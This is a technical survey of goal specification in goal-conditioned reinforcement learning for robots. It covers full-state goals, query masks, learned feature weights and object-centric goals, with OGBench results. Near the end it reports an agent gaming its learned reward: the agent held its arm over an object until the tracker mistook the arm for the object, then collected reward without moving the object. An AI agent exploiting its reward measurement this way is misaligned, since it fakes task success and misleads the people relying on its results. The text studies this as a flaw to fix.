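A designer who worries about forgetting a feature can put every feature in the goal. For the cube on the shelf, the user would supply one complete reference state, with the cube in place, the glass upright beside it and the arm withdrawn. An outcome with a broken glass then fails to meet the goal even if the designer never thought about glasses, as long as the state includes the glass. But a perfect placement also fails if the arm's elbow is in the wrong position.

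### What else the agent has to match

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of simulated tasks in which every goal is a full state. In the simplest robot-arm task, the arm moves one cube, and the state has 28 numbers. Twelve are the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, seven describe the gripper, three give the cube's position, and six give its rotation in two forms. A user who only cares where the cube ends up must still specify the other 25 numbers.

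A full-state goal requires the arm to match its pose in the reference state as well as place the cube. If the arm needs 20 steps to place the cube and 15 more to reach that pose, the undiscounted return is 15 lower than with a goal that specifies only the cube's position, even though the cube arrives at the same time.

Velocities are even harder to match. If the gripper is moving at 50 cm/s in the reference state, the agent has to pass through that pose at that speed. It can't stay there, because at 50 cm/s the gripper moves 2 cm in 0.04 seconds.

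A reference state can also require changes that nobody wants. If the glass stood on the left of the shelf in the recording and stands on the right today, the arm must move it to reach a full-state goal. To prevent this, the user has to copy the glass's current position into the reference state, which again requires someone to think of the glass.

Using the full state as the goal also makes training harder. Suppose two recorded episodes end with the cube in the same place, but the arm withdraws to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the goal is the cube's position, both episodes are examples of reaching the same goal. If it is the full state, their goals differ, and the agent has to learn that the first 20 steps of each episode have the same purpose.

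### Training on full states and scoring the objects

Park and colleagues study offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot act until training is over. They chose full-state goals so that any recorded state can serve as a goal without a person deciding which features matter.

In the value-learning formula, the agent gets a reward of 0 only if the current state equals the goal exactly. Two recorded states of a moving arm are almost never identical in all 28 numbers, so the agent gets a 0 almost only when the algorithm picks the transition's own state as the goal. It has to learn everything else by working backwards from those cases.

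The tests after training are much more lenient. Park and colleagues ignore the arm's pose when they score manipulation tasks, and for cubes they check only position, not rotation.

| Task | Numbers in the goal | What the success test checks |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 2 | location of the point |
| AntMaze | 29 | location of the four-legged robot |
| HumanoidMaze | 69 | location of the humanoid |
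| AntSoccer | 42 | location of the ball |
| Cube, with one to four cubes | 28 to 55 | position of every cube |
| Scene | 40 | cube position and the state of the other objects |
| Puzzle | 55 to 115 | colours of the buttons |

A test episode ends as soon as the agent passes, so the arm never has to fully match the reference pose. An agent trained on full-state goals can still get a perfect score if it gets the objects into their goal state first. Any loss in its score therefore comes from what it failed to learn, not from a stricter test.

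Park and colleagues also provide versions of the tasks whose goals contain only the tested features, but they report no results for those versions. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* compares such goals with full-state goals and adds a third option, in which the user chooses the features after training.

### One achieved state as evidence for many goals

Hindsight relabeling normally turns an achieved state into one goal. The central observation in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* is that an agent that reaches a state has also reached every goal set containing that state. For example, if the arm reached a state with the cube at a certain point and the gripper open, it also reached "cube at that point" and "gripper open".

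To say which goal set is meant, the method uses a query q, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per number in the state. A one marks a goal feature and a zero marks a free feature. The request then has two parts, a reference state g that supplies the target values and a query that says which of them count. The success test is

(1/n) × Σ q_i (s′_i − g_i)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of ones in q. This is a mean squared error over the chosen features, so it can hide a large error in one of them.

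In this example, a state has four numbers, all in centimetres: the cube's horizontal position and height, then the gripper's horizontal position and opening. The reference state is (20, 0, 35, 8), the agent is in state (21, 0, 5, 0), and ε is 4.

| Query | What counts | Mean squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | the cube | 0.5 | success |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | the gripper's position | 900 | failure |
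| (0, 0, 0, 1) | the gripper's opening | 64 | failure |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | everything | 241.25 | failure |

With four numbers there are 15 non-empty queries, and with 28 there are about 268 million. A query of all ones gives the full-state goal, and a fixed query gives ordinary relabeling with a fixed projection m.

The network receives the query together with masked copies of the current state and the reference state. In the example with query (1, 1, 0, 0), the masked reference is (20, 0, ·, ·), where each dot is a placeholder value learned during training. Without the mask, the network would receive a target of 35 for the gripper and would have to learn to ignore it. Using zeros or random numbers as placeholders gave worse results. The policy still receives the unmasked current state as a separate input.

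### How training with queries works

Each training update follows these steps:

1. Pick a recorded transition.
2. Pick a reference state. When the algorithm trains its value estimates, this is the transition's own state 20% of the time, a later state from the same recording 50% of the time, and a random state from the whole dataset otherwise. When it trains the policy, it always uses a later state.
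3. Pick a query at random.
4. Mask the current state and the reference state with the query.
5. Decide success with the test above, using only the features that the query marks.
6. Update the network with the learning algorithm's usual rule.

Only steps 3 to 5 are new, so the method works with many existing algorithms.

The queries chosen in step 3 determine what the trained model can answer. By default, 15% of queries mark the full state, 15% mark a random scatter of features, and 70% mark one to four blocks of neighbouring numbers, each covering 15% to 40% of the state. This default requires no knowledge of what the numbers mean, although it helps that related numbers are usually listed together. In a second version, the queries mark named groups such as "cube position" or "gripper opening".

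### Scores with full states, queries and a fixed projection

The researchers compared full-state goals, queries and a fixed projection that returns exactly the features in the official success test. They used five learning algorithms and trained each one five times per task with different random seeds:

- GCBC imitates the recorded actions that led to a goal.
- CRL learns to tell the states that followed an action from random ones.
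- GCIVL estimates the value of states.
- GCIQL estimates the value of actions as well.
- GCDL estimates how many steps remain. The researchers built it for diagnosis rather than as a competitor.

Five of the tasks involved manipulation. Four used either one cube or two, each with two kinds of recordings, and the fifth, Scene, used a cube, a drawer and a window. The average success rate over all learners and tasks was 24.5% with full-state goals, 55.0% with queries and 60.6% with the fixed projection. Queries beat full-state goals in 24 of the 25 combinations of learner and task. The exception was CRL on Scene, where success fell from 7% to 5%.

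The table gives success rates in per cent for each learner. The manipulation columns are averages over the five tasks.

| Learner | Manipulation, full state | Manipulation, query | Manipulation, projection | AntMaze, full state | AntMaze, query | AntMaze, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 11 | 39 | 45 | 18 | 44 | 54 |
| CRL | 11 | 34 | 47 | 21 | 28 | 94 |
| GCIVL | 44 | 76 | 82 | 82 | 54 | 91 |
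| GCIQL | 32 | 55 | 74 | 61 | 30 | 65 |
| GCDL | 24 | 71 | 55 | 95 | 93 | 96 |

The averages make queries look closer to the fixed projection than they usually are. With GCDL, queries did 16 points better than the projection, mostly because the projection reached only 9% on one of the two-cube tasks. Excluding GCDL, queries average 51% and the projection 62%, a gap of 11 points instead of 6.

PointMaze is a useful control because its state is just the location of a point and the success test uses both coordinates, so there is nothing to leave out of the goal. The three methods scored nearly the same there, at 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6%. This makes it less likely that queries help on other tasks for some unrelated reason, such as the extra network inputs.

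During one successful episode, the version of GCDL trained on full-state goals estimated throughout that the goal was nearly as far away as possible, even as the cube arrived. With queries, GCDL's estimate fell as the cube got closer. A policy that learns from the full-state estimate gets almost no sign that moving the cube is progress. This is a single episode with a single learner, but it fits the scores.

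They also report that queries help most on the tasks where the fixed projection helps most. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both gains are measured against the same full-state score. If that score happens to be low on a task, both gains go up.

### Where queries did worse

In AntMaze, queries lowered GCIVL's success rate from 82% to 54% and GCIQL's from 61% to 30%, even though the task seems ideal for them because 27 of the state's 29 numbers don't count toward the goal. Ignoring those numbers helps, since the fixed projection improved on the full state with every learner. The drop must therefore come from learning from so many different queries.

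One likely reason is that the algorithm picks blocks covering at least 15% of the state, which is more than four numbers here, while the official test needs only two. The agent therefore rarely practises going to a location without also having to match something else, such as a leg position. With queries for named groups, the average over the five learners rose from 50% to 68%, whereas on the manipulation tasks it stayed at 55.0%. But GCIVL and GCIQL still did worse than with full-state goals, at 68% and 34%, so this explanation is incomplete. The researchers mention that training on mixed queries may cause interference, where improving on one kind of goal makes the network worse at another.

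### How much depends on the baseline

Some of the full-state scores are much lower than those Park and colleagues published for the same tasks. The difference is largest for GCIQL.

| Task | Full state, Park and colleagues | Full state, *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, "play" data | 68 | 29 | 92 |
| One cube, "noisy" data | 99 | 93 | 100 |
| Two cubes, "play" data | 40 | 2 | 23 |
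| Two cubes, "noisy" data | 23 | 26 | 32 |
| Scene | 51 | 12 | 29 |

The average is 56% in the first column and 55% in the last. For this learner, the advantage of queries disappears if we compare them with the earlier full-state results.

Park and colleagues trained for a million updates of 1,024 transitions each and tuned some settings for each group of tasks. The 2026 experiments used 200,000 updates of 8,192 transitions each, a schedule chosen to fit on one graphics card, with no tuning. Queries might also have scored higher with the longer schedule, so the comparison across papers isn't a fair test either.

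For the four learners that both teams used, full-state goals average 30% on these five tasks in Park and colleagues' results and 25% in the later results, compared with 51% for queries. Queries therefore probably do better on average, but the size of their advantage for any one learner is uncertain. The same problem affects CRL in AntMaze, where the fixed projection appears to raise the success rate from 21% to 94%, but Park and colleagues got 95% with full-state goals.

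The size of the loss also depends on the recordings. The "noisy" recordings contain larger random deviations, so they cover a wider range of states. In the 2026 experiments, GCIQL lost 68 points with full-state goals on the one-cube "play" data but only 7 on the "noisy" data. Park and colleagues found that removing the noise altogether cut GCIQL's success on the one-cube task from 99% to 6%. Designers who must use full-state goals may therefore gain a lot from more varied data.

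### One model and seven success tests

Queries are mainly meant to let one trained model pursue different goals. The researchers tested this on the one-cube task with GCIQL and "noisy" data, where all three methods do well on the official test. They took new reference states from recordings held out of training and rejected any that the starting state nearly satisfied. Each model ran 100 episodes per test. Positions had to be within 4 cm (3 cm for a lifted cube) and yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis, within 20°. An episode counted as a success if it met these limits at any step.

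| Features that count | Full-state training | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and yaw | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, yaw and opening | 59% | 85% |
| Cube yaw | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and yaw | 52% | 29% |

When the task is only to move the gripper to a point, the agent trained on full states also has to bring the cube to its position in the reference state. The model with queries can ignore the cube's position, and its success rate is 20 percentage points higher.

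In the last row, full-state training does better. The model with queries reaches almost every cube position and 57% of the yaws. If the two successes were independent, it would reach both together about 57% of the time, but it does so only 29% of the time. That is 23 points below full-state training, and the standard deviation between training runs is 4 or 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

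The agent trained on full-state goals scores only 6 points lower when the test adds position to yaw. We should expect a small drop, because this agent can't be told which features count. It tries to reproduce the whole state in both tests, so when it gets the yaw right, it usually gets the position right too. With queries, the agent gets a different instruction for each test, and being able to follow the yaw and position instructions separately doesn't guarantee that it can follow the combined one.

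The order of the numbers in the state may be part of the reason. The gripper's position and yaw are next to each other near the middle of the list, while four other numbers separate the cube's position from its yaw, which comes last. A block chosen by the training rule covers both gripper features about 16% of the time, but both cube features only about 2% of the time. Training also covers the end of the list less often, since only blocks that end there include the last number. This would fit the low score on cube yaw alone, although full-state training, which always includes yaw, does no better on that test.

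The extra features in a full-state goal may also contain useful hints. If the gripper is still holding the cube in the reference state, the gripper's yaw shows how to grasp the cube so that it ends up facing the right way. A query for only the cube's position and yaw masks this information.

The researchers suggest limited data, limited exploration or interference between features as explanations, but the experiment can't separate them. Two further tests would help. The first would give the model with queries the same reference states and mark all 28 numbers, as was done in 15% of its training. If the model then reached about 52%, the missing hints or the choice of training queries would be more likely causes than a general loss of skill. The second would train with queries for named groups and repeat the seven tests.

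The result shows that a designer cannot infer a model's success on a combination of features from its success on each feature alone. It comes from only one task and one learner, so full-state goals may not be better for rotation in general.

### Theory on the number of goal dimensions

The earlier paper *Goal-Conditioned Q-learning as Knowledge Distillation* (Levine and Feizi, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect that larger goals need more data. It describes an environment in which the state, action and goal are all lists of d numbers. At each step, the environment rotates the agent's action by a fixed but unknown rotation and adds the result to the state. The reward is higher the further the state lies in the direction of the goal. The agent has to learn the rotation to act well.

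A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 unknowns, which is 3 for d = 3 and 378 for d = 28. In standard Q-learning, each transition gives the Q-function a single number to match, so the number of transitions needed grows at least with d². Levine and Feizi's method also matches how that number would change if each part of the goal changed slightly. Each transition then supplies d more numbers, so the number of transitions needed grows only in proportion to d.

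They tested the method on a simpler task, in which the agent moves through a d-dimensional space and must get every coordinate within 0.1 of its target. Each coordinate ranges from −5 to 5, so a random state matches the target on a given coordinate about 1 time in 50. It matches on all of them about once in 300 million tries for d = 5 and once in 10³⁴ for d = 20. Their method clearly beat ordinary learning with hindsight relabeling for d = 10 and d = 20. It also learned faster on HandReach, whose goals have 15 numbers, but did no better at turning a block, whose goals have seven.

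This theory supports the case against full-state goals only indirectly. In Levine and Feizi's environments, the state grows along with the goal, and every feature matters, whereas adding the arm's pose to a robot's goal enlarges only the goal. Levine and Feizi also call one of their two constructed environments a bit contrived. And they count stored transitions, but relabeling can create some of these from existing ones, so the number of real steps may grow more slowly than their count.

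The number of dimensions in the goal also predicts difficulty poorly across tasks. In Park and colleagues' results for the medium-sized maze, all six algorithms did better in AntMaze, where the goal has 29 numbers, than in PointMaze, where it has two. CRL reached 95% in AntMaze and 29% in PointMaze. Park and colleagues list this as an open question. They also offer versions of the tasks in which the goal is a camera image of 12,288 numbers. HIQL, an algorithm that sets itself intermediate goals, solved the one-cube task 89% of the time from images and 15% from the 28-number state. The images may be easier partly because the arm is transparent in them and a single image doesn't show velocities. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in how HIQL learns to represent its intermediate goals.

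The number of extra features seems to matter less than whether they are hard to match and unrelated to the task. Adding a cube's height to the goal makes it almost no harder to reach if the cube will rest on a table anyway. Adding six joint velocities makes the goal much harder to reach without specifying where the cube should go.

### What the scores leave out

All these experiments used simulators that provide the exact value of every feature. A query needs a list of numbers that are named or at least separate, and a robot with only a camera has no "cube position" entry to select. The researchers expect that images would need a learned substitute, such as keypoints or a separate description of each object.

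The scores also don't measure how much an agent disturbs features the goal leaves free. In the Scene task, the official test includes the drawer and the window, so an agent that leaves the drawer open when the goal has it closed will fail. But when the query marks only the gripper's position, the cube is free, and the model's 98% on that test includes any episodes in which the arm knocked the cube across the table on the way. Full-state training scored 78%, but its agent's goal did include the cube's position, although the reference state often required the cube to move. Without a record of the cube's position in those episodes, we can't tell which agent a user would prefer.

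## Learning which features count

Listing the goal features by hand only works if someone can name them. Researchers have tried to replace the list with something easier to supply, such as examples of finished tasks, answers to simple questions about images, or the agent's own experience. Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2021 and are no longer current. The 2026 work that learns features from recorded data mostly uses them to help the agent choose actions, and doesn't change the success test.

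### Weights from examples of success

A user who can't say which features matter may still be able to provide a few dozen examples of states in which the task is done. *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse* (Pong, 2021) describes DisCo RL (distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning), which uses such examples to weight the features. The less a feature varies across the examples, the more weight it gets.

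The algorithm fits a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several features, to the examples. The mean μ is the average successful state. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The reward for a state s is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

If the features vary independently, the formula divides each error by the feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes half.

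Suppose the standard deviation across the examples is 1 cm for the cube's position and 20 cm for the gripper's. A 10 cm error is then 10 standard deviations for the cube but only half of one for the gripper. Squaring and halving these values gives penalties of 50 and 0.125, so the agent loses 400 times as much reward for misplacing the cube as for misplacing the gripper by the same distance.

Pong also removes small weights by setting every entry of Σ⁻¹ with an absolute value below 0.25 to zero. For an independent feature, the entry is 1 divided by the variance, so this rule drops any feature with a standard deviation above 2 units. In centimetres, the gripper's entry is 0.0025, so its position becomes a free feature. In metres, the same examples give entries of 10,000 for the cube and 25 for the gripper, so both stay. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to choose the units carefully.

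DisCo RL produces a graded reward, but a threshold on the weighted squared error would turn it into a success test. For a cube whose three coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 cm, a threshold of 7.8 accepts about 95% of states that resemble the examples. This corresponds to a tolerance of 2.8 cm, derived from the examples rather than chosen by the designer.

The algorithm also uses hindsight relabeling, replacing the mean with a state the agent reached later in the episode and drawing a covariance at random from those in its memory. The covariance acts like a query with graded weights instead of ones and zeros. As with a fixed projection, a feature that the examples leave unconstrained stays unconstrained in the relabeled data.

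### When the examples have an accident in common

If the person who collects the examples parks the gripper in the same place before each recording, its position might vary by only 0.5 cm. That position now gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, four times the cube's. The table gives the reward for three end states, with the minus sign dropped and before any small weights are set to zero.

| End state | Cost if the gripper varied by 20 cm | Cost if the gripper was parked |
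|---|---|---|
| Cube on target, gripper 10 cm from its average position | 0.125 | 200 |
| Cube 10 cm off, gripper at its average position | 50 | 50 |
| Cube 19 cm off, gripper at its average position | 180.5 | 180.5 |

When the gripper is parked in the examples, the agent prefers leaving the cube 19 cm from its target to ending with the gripper 10 cm from its parking place. The user never asked for this, but the examples are consistent with it.

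The same mechanism can be useful. If a glass stands upright in the same spot in every example, its position also gets a large weight, and the agent loses reward for knocking it over even if nobody thought about the glass. DisCo RL can't distinguish a habit from a preference, because both appear as low variance. And if the glass starts somewhere else, the agent is rewarded for moving it to the usual spot, as it would be with a full-state goal.

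A user can show that a feature doesn't matter by varying it across the recorded goal states, for example by putting the gripper in a different place each time. The user still has to list features this way, but now the list is of those that don't matter. Forgetting one makes the goal too strict, whereas forgetting a relevant feature in a hand-written goal makes it too loose. If the object is breakable, a goal that is too strict is probably better than one that is too loose.

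The number of examples also limits what the algorithm can learn. In Pong, it used 30 to 50. With 30 examples, a variance estimate is typically off by about a quarter, which hardly matters when the weights differ by a factor of 400. Estimating a full covariance matrix takes more data, because the estimate has no inverse unless there are more examples than features. Thirty examples would be just enough for the 28 features in OGBench's one-cube task but too few for the 40 in its Scene task, unless the designer ignored correlations or added a small constant to each variance.

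### Relations between objects and choices between places

The covariance can also express a relation between two objects. Suppose a cube belongs in a box, and the examples show the box in many places, with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The cube is always within about 1 cm of the box's centre. Let c and b be the errors of the cube and the box from their average positions. The reward then works out as

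r = −½ [(c − b)² + 0.0025 b²]

The penalty is 0.125 when the cube and the box are both 10 cm to the right of average, but 50 when only the cube is. The agent therefore learns to put the cube in the box wherever the box is, a goal that a fixed target position can't express. It may also learn to slide the box under the cube, as with the movable table.

A single Gaussian fails when the cube has several acceptable positions. If half the examples have the cube at 0 cm and half have it at 40 cm, the mean is 20 cm, and the agent gets the highest reward for putting the cube where no example has it. Pong uses a mixture of four Gaussians for this case, each with its own mean and covariance.

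In a third version, the weights depend on the request. The user supplies pairs of states: a final arrangement s_f, and a state s in which one step towards it is complete, such as the red block being in its final place. The algorithm fits a joint Gaussian to the pairs. For a new final arrangement, it computes

mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (s_f − μ₂)

covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁

where 1 refers to the state after the step and 2 to the final arrangement. Suppose the red block's final position varies by 20 cm between tasks, and its position after the first step is always within 1 cm of it. The variances are then 401 and 400, and the covariance is 400. If a new task puts the red block 15 cm to the right of average, the target for the first step is also 15 cm to the right, with a variance of 401 − 400 = 1. A blue block that may be anywhere after the first step has a covariance of zero with its final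 position, so its variance stays at 400 and it hardly counts.

The examples for each step have to show the objects from earlier steps where those steps placed them. Suppose the arm places a red block first and a blue block second. If the examples for the blue block show the red block in varying positions, the second goal doesn't specify where the red block should be, and the arm may knock it out of place.

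### How well the learned weights worked

In one of Pong's simulated tasks, a robot arm had to put a red block into a box and ignore three other blocks. In another, a cursor had to move an object to any one of four places, and in a third, the arm had to reach a fixed point using only camera images. DisCo RL ended about as close to the target as an agent trained on the true reward. It consistently beat VICE, an older method that trains a classifier to distinguish the examples from the states the agent visits. VICE then rewards the agent for states that look like examples. It often failed to learn, possibly because its developers designed it for hundreds or thousands of examples.

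The version with pairs of states solved more steps of longer tasks, such as putting four blocks into a box and attaching three shelves to a pole, than VICE or hindsight relabeling did. The comparison with relabeling favours DisCo RL, because the relabeling agent tried to reach the whole final arrangement at once and had no examples of the intermediate steps. Pong expected the relabeling agent to learn more slowly for this reason.

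In the red-block task, the scores measure whether the agent learned to pursue the right object, but not what happened to the three blocks it was supposed to ignore.

### Yes-or-no questions about pairs of images

DisCo RL's Gaussian works best when the state already lists separate features. A robot with only a camera first has to measure those features from its images. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) proposed using questions such as "In which image is the door opened wider?" to teach the robot these measurements. The paper calls this approach weakly supervised control because each answer contains less information than a measured angle.

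The user first names several factors, such as the door's angle, the gripper's position and the brightness of the light, and marks the ones that matter for the tasks. The algorithm then runs in two stages:

1. It trains an encoder e, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, with one number for each factor. To do this, it trains a second network to generate pairs of images that fit given answers, and a third to distinguish these pairs from real ones. The encoder learns to recover the numbers behind each generated image.
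2. It keeps only the numbers for the marked factors. At the start of an episode, it picks a goal either from a past image or at random between the smallest and largest values in the labelled data. The reward is −‖e(s′) − g‖², the negative squared distance between the kept numbers and the goal. Relabeled goals come from later states in the episode or from the same random range.

So the goal projection m is the encoder restricted to the marked factors.

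Lee and colleagues trained each encoder on 256 or 512 images of 48 × 48 pixels. There are 32,640 pairs among 256 images, but a person could sort the images by one factor with at most about 1,800 comparisons, and the resulting order determines the rest. At three seconds per comparison, this would take an hour and a half per factor. In the experiments, a simulator produced the images from known factor values, so the researchers could compute the comparisons without asking people.

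The tests covered pushing, picking up objects and opening a door, with changing lights and colours and up to two extra objects as distractions. The method learned faster than three earlier methods that had no labels for the factors, and its advantage was largest in the most varied scenes. It also beat a version of one of these methods that was additionally trained to predict the exact factor values.

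In another comparison, the agent used the encoder only to compute rewards and still drew its practice goals from an unlabelled representation. This improved performance slightly in the harder scenes, but most of the gain came from also drawing the goals from the marked factors. This is because an agent that practises goals such as "brighter light" or "red block over there" wastes much of its training, even if its reward is accurate.

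### What the labels leave to the user

The answers teach the encoder how to measure a factor, but the user still decides which factors to ask about and which to mark. Under weakly supervised control, the user could therefore still forget the glass, this time when choosing factors rather than when writing the success test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that choosing factors may require expertise, and they warn that bad choices could leave the agent "blinded" to part of the world.

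Another limit of comparisons is that they give the order of the images but not the distances between them. Three doors open by 10°, 20° and 80° produce the same answers as three open by 10°, 70° and 80°. A tolerance of 0.1 in the encoder's units may therefore mean 2° in one part of the range and 10° in another. In the pushing tasks, the learned distance followed the true distance more closely than distance in an unlabelled representation did, but a designer who needs a tolerance in degrees would still have to calibrate the encoder against real measurements.

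Factors that move together are also hard to separate. When the gripper holds an object, their positions are almost the same, so an encoder trained mostly on such images could output the gripper's position as the object's. In the images for the pick-up tasks, the object was on the ground in 80% and in the gripper in the rest, which gives the encoder many examples where the two positions differ.

### Weights from what the agent can control

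Other methods ask nothing of the user. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choices influence what happens next. An agent has high empowerment if an observer could infer its goal from the state it reaches. The agent therefore maximizes the average of

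log q(g | s) − log p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of being given goal g, and q(g | s) is the observer's estimate that the goal was g after seeing state s.

If q is a Gaussian centred on the state, with the same fixed variance for every feature, the objective becomes the negative squared distance to the goal, an ordinary reward for goal-reaching. Choi and colleagues propose learning a separate variance for each feature instead.

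It is easy to work out which variance the algorithm will learn. For one feature with standard deviation σ, the average of log q is, apart from a constant,

−M / (2σ²) − log σ

where M is the agent's mean squared error on that feature. This is largest when σ² = M. The learned variance is thus the agent's own squared error, and the features that the agent already controls well get the largest weights.

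Choi and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that moves in two directions, with random gusts in one of them. The learned value was 0.368 for the calm direction and 1.648 for the windy one, so in their reward formula an error in the calm direction counts about 4.5 times as much as one in the windy direction. In a version with ten directions, the agent learned to reach its goals in the calm directions sooner than an agent with equal weights.

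### Whether people want what the agent can control

A state feature driven by wind is worth ignoring because no policy can do much about it. But for most of its early training, a robot arm rarely touches a cube, so it has about as little control over the cube as over the wind, while its own gripper responds to every command. Selecting features by how much the arm currently controls them could therefore favor the gripper and ignore the cube.

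If the arm typically misses its goal by 1 cm for the gripper and 15 cm for the cube, the learned variances are 1 and 225. The resulting costs can be compared with those from the user's examples.

| Feature | Spread in the examples | Cost of a 10 cm error | Agent's typical miss | Cost of a 10 cm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 1 cm | 50 | 15 cm | 0.22 |
| Gripper position | 20 cm | 0.125 | 1 cm | 50 |

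The weights from the agent's own experience reverse the ranking. An agent that brings the gripper within 1 cm of its goal but leaves the cube 15 cm away has a cost of 1, while one that pushes the cube to within 5 cm but ends with the gripper 8 cm off has a cost of 32. The weights would change if the agent learned to push reliably, but the reward gives it little incentive to start pushing.

This example is a calculation, and Choi and colleagues did not test the learned variances on an arm with an object. But some indirect evidence suggests that agents settle for the easy part. Pong describes a task in which a robot is given a goal image and must push a puck to one place, then move its hand to another. Earlier methods typically got the hand close to its target but did much worse with the puck. In a separate pick-up task, agents trained with earlier methods hardly improved their rate of picking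 up the object after the first 100,000 steps.

Pong's remedy for the pick-up task is Skew-Fit, which chooses goals the agent has rarely seen. Once the arm had lifted the object a few times by chance, states with a lifted object became frequent goals, and the arm practised lifting. But rarity is no better a guide to what people want. A glass on the floor is also a rare state, so Skew-Fit would have the arm practise putting it there.

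CURIOUS, an algorithm from 2019, uses learning progress instead. It starts with several hand-made goal spaces, each with its own projection, such as the gripper's position or a cube's position. It practises most in the spaces where the agent's success rate is changing fastest. Suppose the success rate is 98% and rising by 1 point for the gripper, 45% and rising by 24 points for a near cube, and stuck at 0% for a cube out of reach. Nearly all the practice then goes to the near cube. A measure of control alone can't filter out both the mastered gripper and the cube out of reach. CURIOUS also ignores the sign of the change, so a skill that the agent is forgetting gets more practice again.

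CURIOUS uses learning progress only to choose what to practise next. A person wrote the goal spaces, so if none of them includes the glass, learning progress won't add it. The agent's control over a feature seems closer to a necessary condition for including it in a goal than a sufficient one. Asking for a state the agent can't reach is pointless, but most states it can reach are of no interest to anyone.

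### Learned axes that don't match named features

A projection can mix features as well as weight them. Choi and colleagues trained an agent that moves a point, giving it observations in which every number was a mix of the true x and y coordinates. The agent learned a linear map from observations to goals and recovered two perpendicular directions, though these could be rotated or mirrored relative to the original axes.

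Rotating the learned axes does no harm if the goal keeps both of them, because distances stay the same. It causes problems when a user wants to leave one direction free. If the axes are turned by 45°, keeping the first and dropping the second means checking only x + y. The states (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−100, 103) then all meet the same goal, and no choice of which axes to keep can express "x = 3, any y". The user would have to find out what each learned axis stands for before choosing which to keep.

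A projection that changes during training also affects relabeling, because goals computed with an old projection no longer mean the same thing. Choi and colleagues therefore recompute each relabeled goal with the latest projection. In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had to learn 1,000 behaviours distinct enough for a network to identify from the states they led to. The network identified the behaviour correctly 76% of the time with this relabeling, compared with 10% without it.

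### Goals made of separate objects

Much of the difficulty comes from describing a whole scene with a single list of numbers. *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) uses a network that divides each camera image into objects and describes each object by its appearance and location. The network learns to do this from 10,000 unlabelled images collected by an arm moving at random.

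For each practice episode, the algorithm picks an object in view and samples a new location for it as the goal. To compute the reward, it finds the object in the current image that looks most like the chosen one and takes the negative distance between that object's location and the goal. If no object looks similar enough, the agent gets a fixed penalty. The goal projection therefore returns only one object's location, and the rest of the scene can vary.

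Given exact positions instead of images, this agent could still rearrange three or four objects, while a standard agent with relabeling, which had to place all the objects at once, failed to rearrange any of them. Both agents did about equally well with two objects. Given images, the object-based agent beat two methods that describe the whole scene with a single list, but did clearly worse than the standard agent given exact positions.

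Dividing a scene into objects does not determine which objects matter. The researchers found that their network had identified the robot's arm as one of the objects. If the algorithm chooses evenly among three blocks and the arm, a quarter of the practice goals will be to move the arm itself. After training, the user supplies a picture of the desired scene, and the agent works through the objects in it one at a time, whether or not the user cares about each one.

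An earlier version of the reward also shows how an agent can exploit a learned measurement. Zadaianchuk and colleagues first followed each object from image to image with the network's own tracker, which relies on the assumption that two objects can't be in the same position, although they can be in a flat camera image. The agent learned to hold its arm directly above the object until the tracker labeled the arm as the object, then moved the arm to the goal and collected the reward without moving the object. Matching objects by appearance fixed this, because the arm doesn't look like a block.

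A hand-written test with true coordinates would have rejected this. So a learned projection adds a new kind of free feature, which is anything that can change in the world without changing the network's output.

### What recent work learns from recorded data

In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a state an agent can ignore when choosing an action. For example, walking around a corner takes much the same leg movements anywhere in a maze, so an agent that ignores its absolute position can learn them from every corner in the recordings.

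Their agent has two levels. The upper level turns the state and the goal into a short-term instruction, and the lower level turns the instruction into an action. In the first version, the algorithm learns the instructions together with the lower level, so that two situations get similar instructions if they call for similar actions. In HIQL, the older method they build on, situations get similar instructions if they are about equally far from success. The second version also bases the lower level's value estimates only on the difference between the current state and the next waypoint.

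The table gives success rates in per cent on some of the OGBench tasks, averaged over four training runs. For each task, the first column gives the result of the best of four comparison methods.

| Task | Best comparison method | Instructions from similar actions | Differences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 buttons | 49 | 78 | 88 |
| Two cubes | 50 | 53 | 67 |
| Scene | 13 | 24 | 21 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 22 | 49 | 38 |
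| Puzzle, 3 × 3 buttons | 100 | 86 | 44 |
| Point in a giant maze | 55 | 48 | 16 |

Over all 15 tasks, the two versions average 34% and 28%, and the best single comparison method averages 19%. The losses include mazes, where the second version drops absolute position, which the agent needs. A waypoint 2 m to the right may be two steps away or behind a wall, and the difference between the agent's position and the waypoint's is the same in both cases.

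These experiments still use OGBench's hand-written success test. Replacing it with the learned abstraction would be a mistake, because the features that matter for choosing an action differ from those that matter for success. The arm's joint angles affect every action it takes, but a user who wants a cube moved doesn't care how they end up. Which face of the cube is on top may not affect how to push it, but it could be exactly what the user wants changed. The abstraction would include a glass only if the recorded actions depended on it, for instance because the people who made the recordings steered around it.

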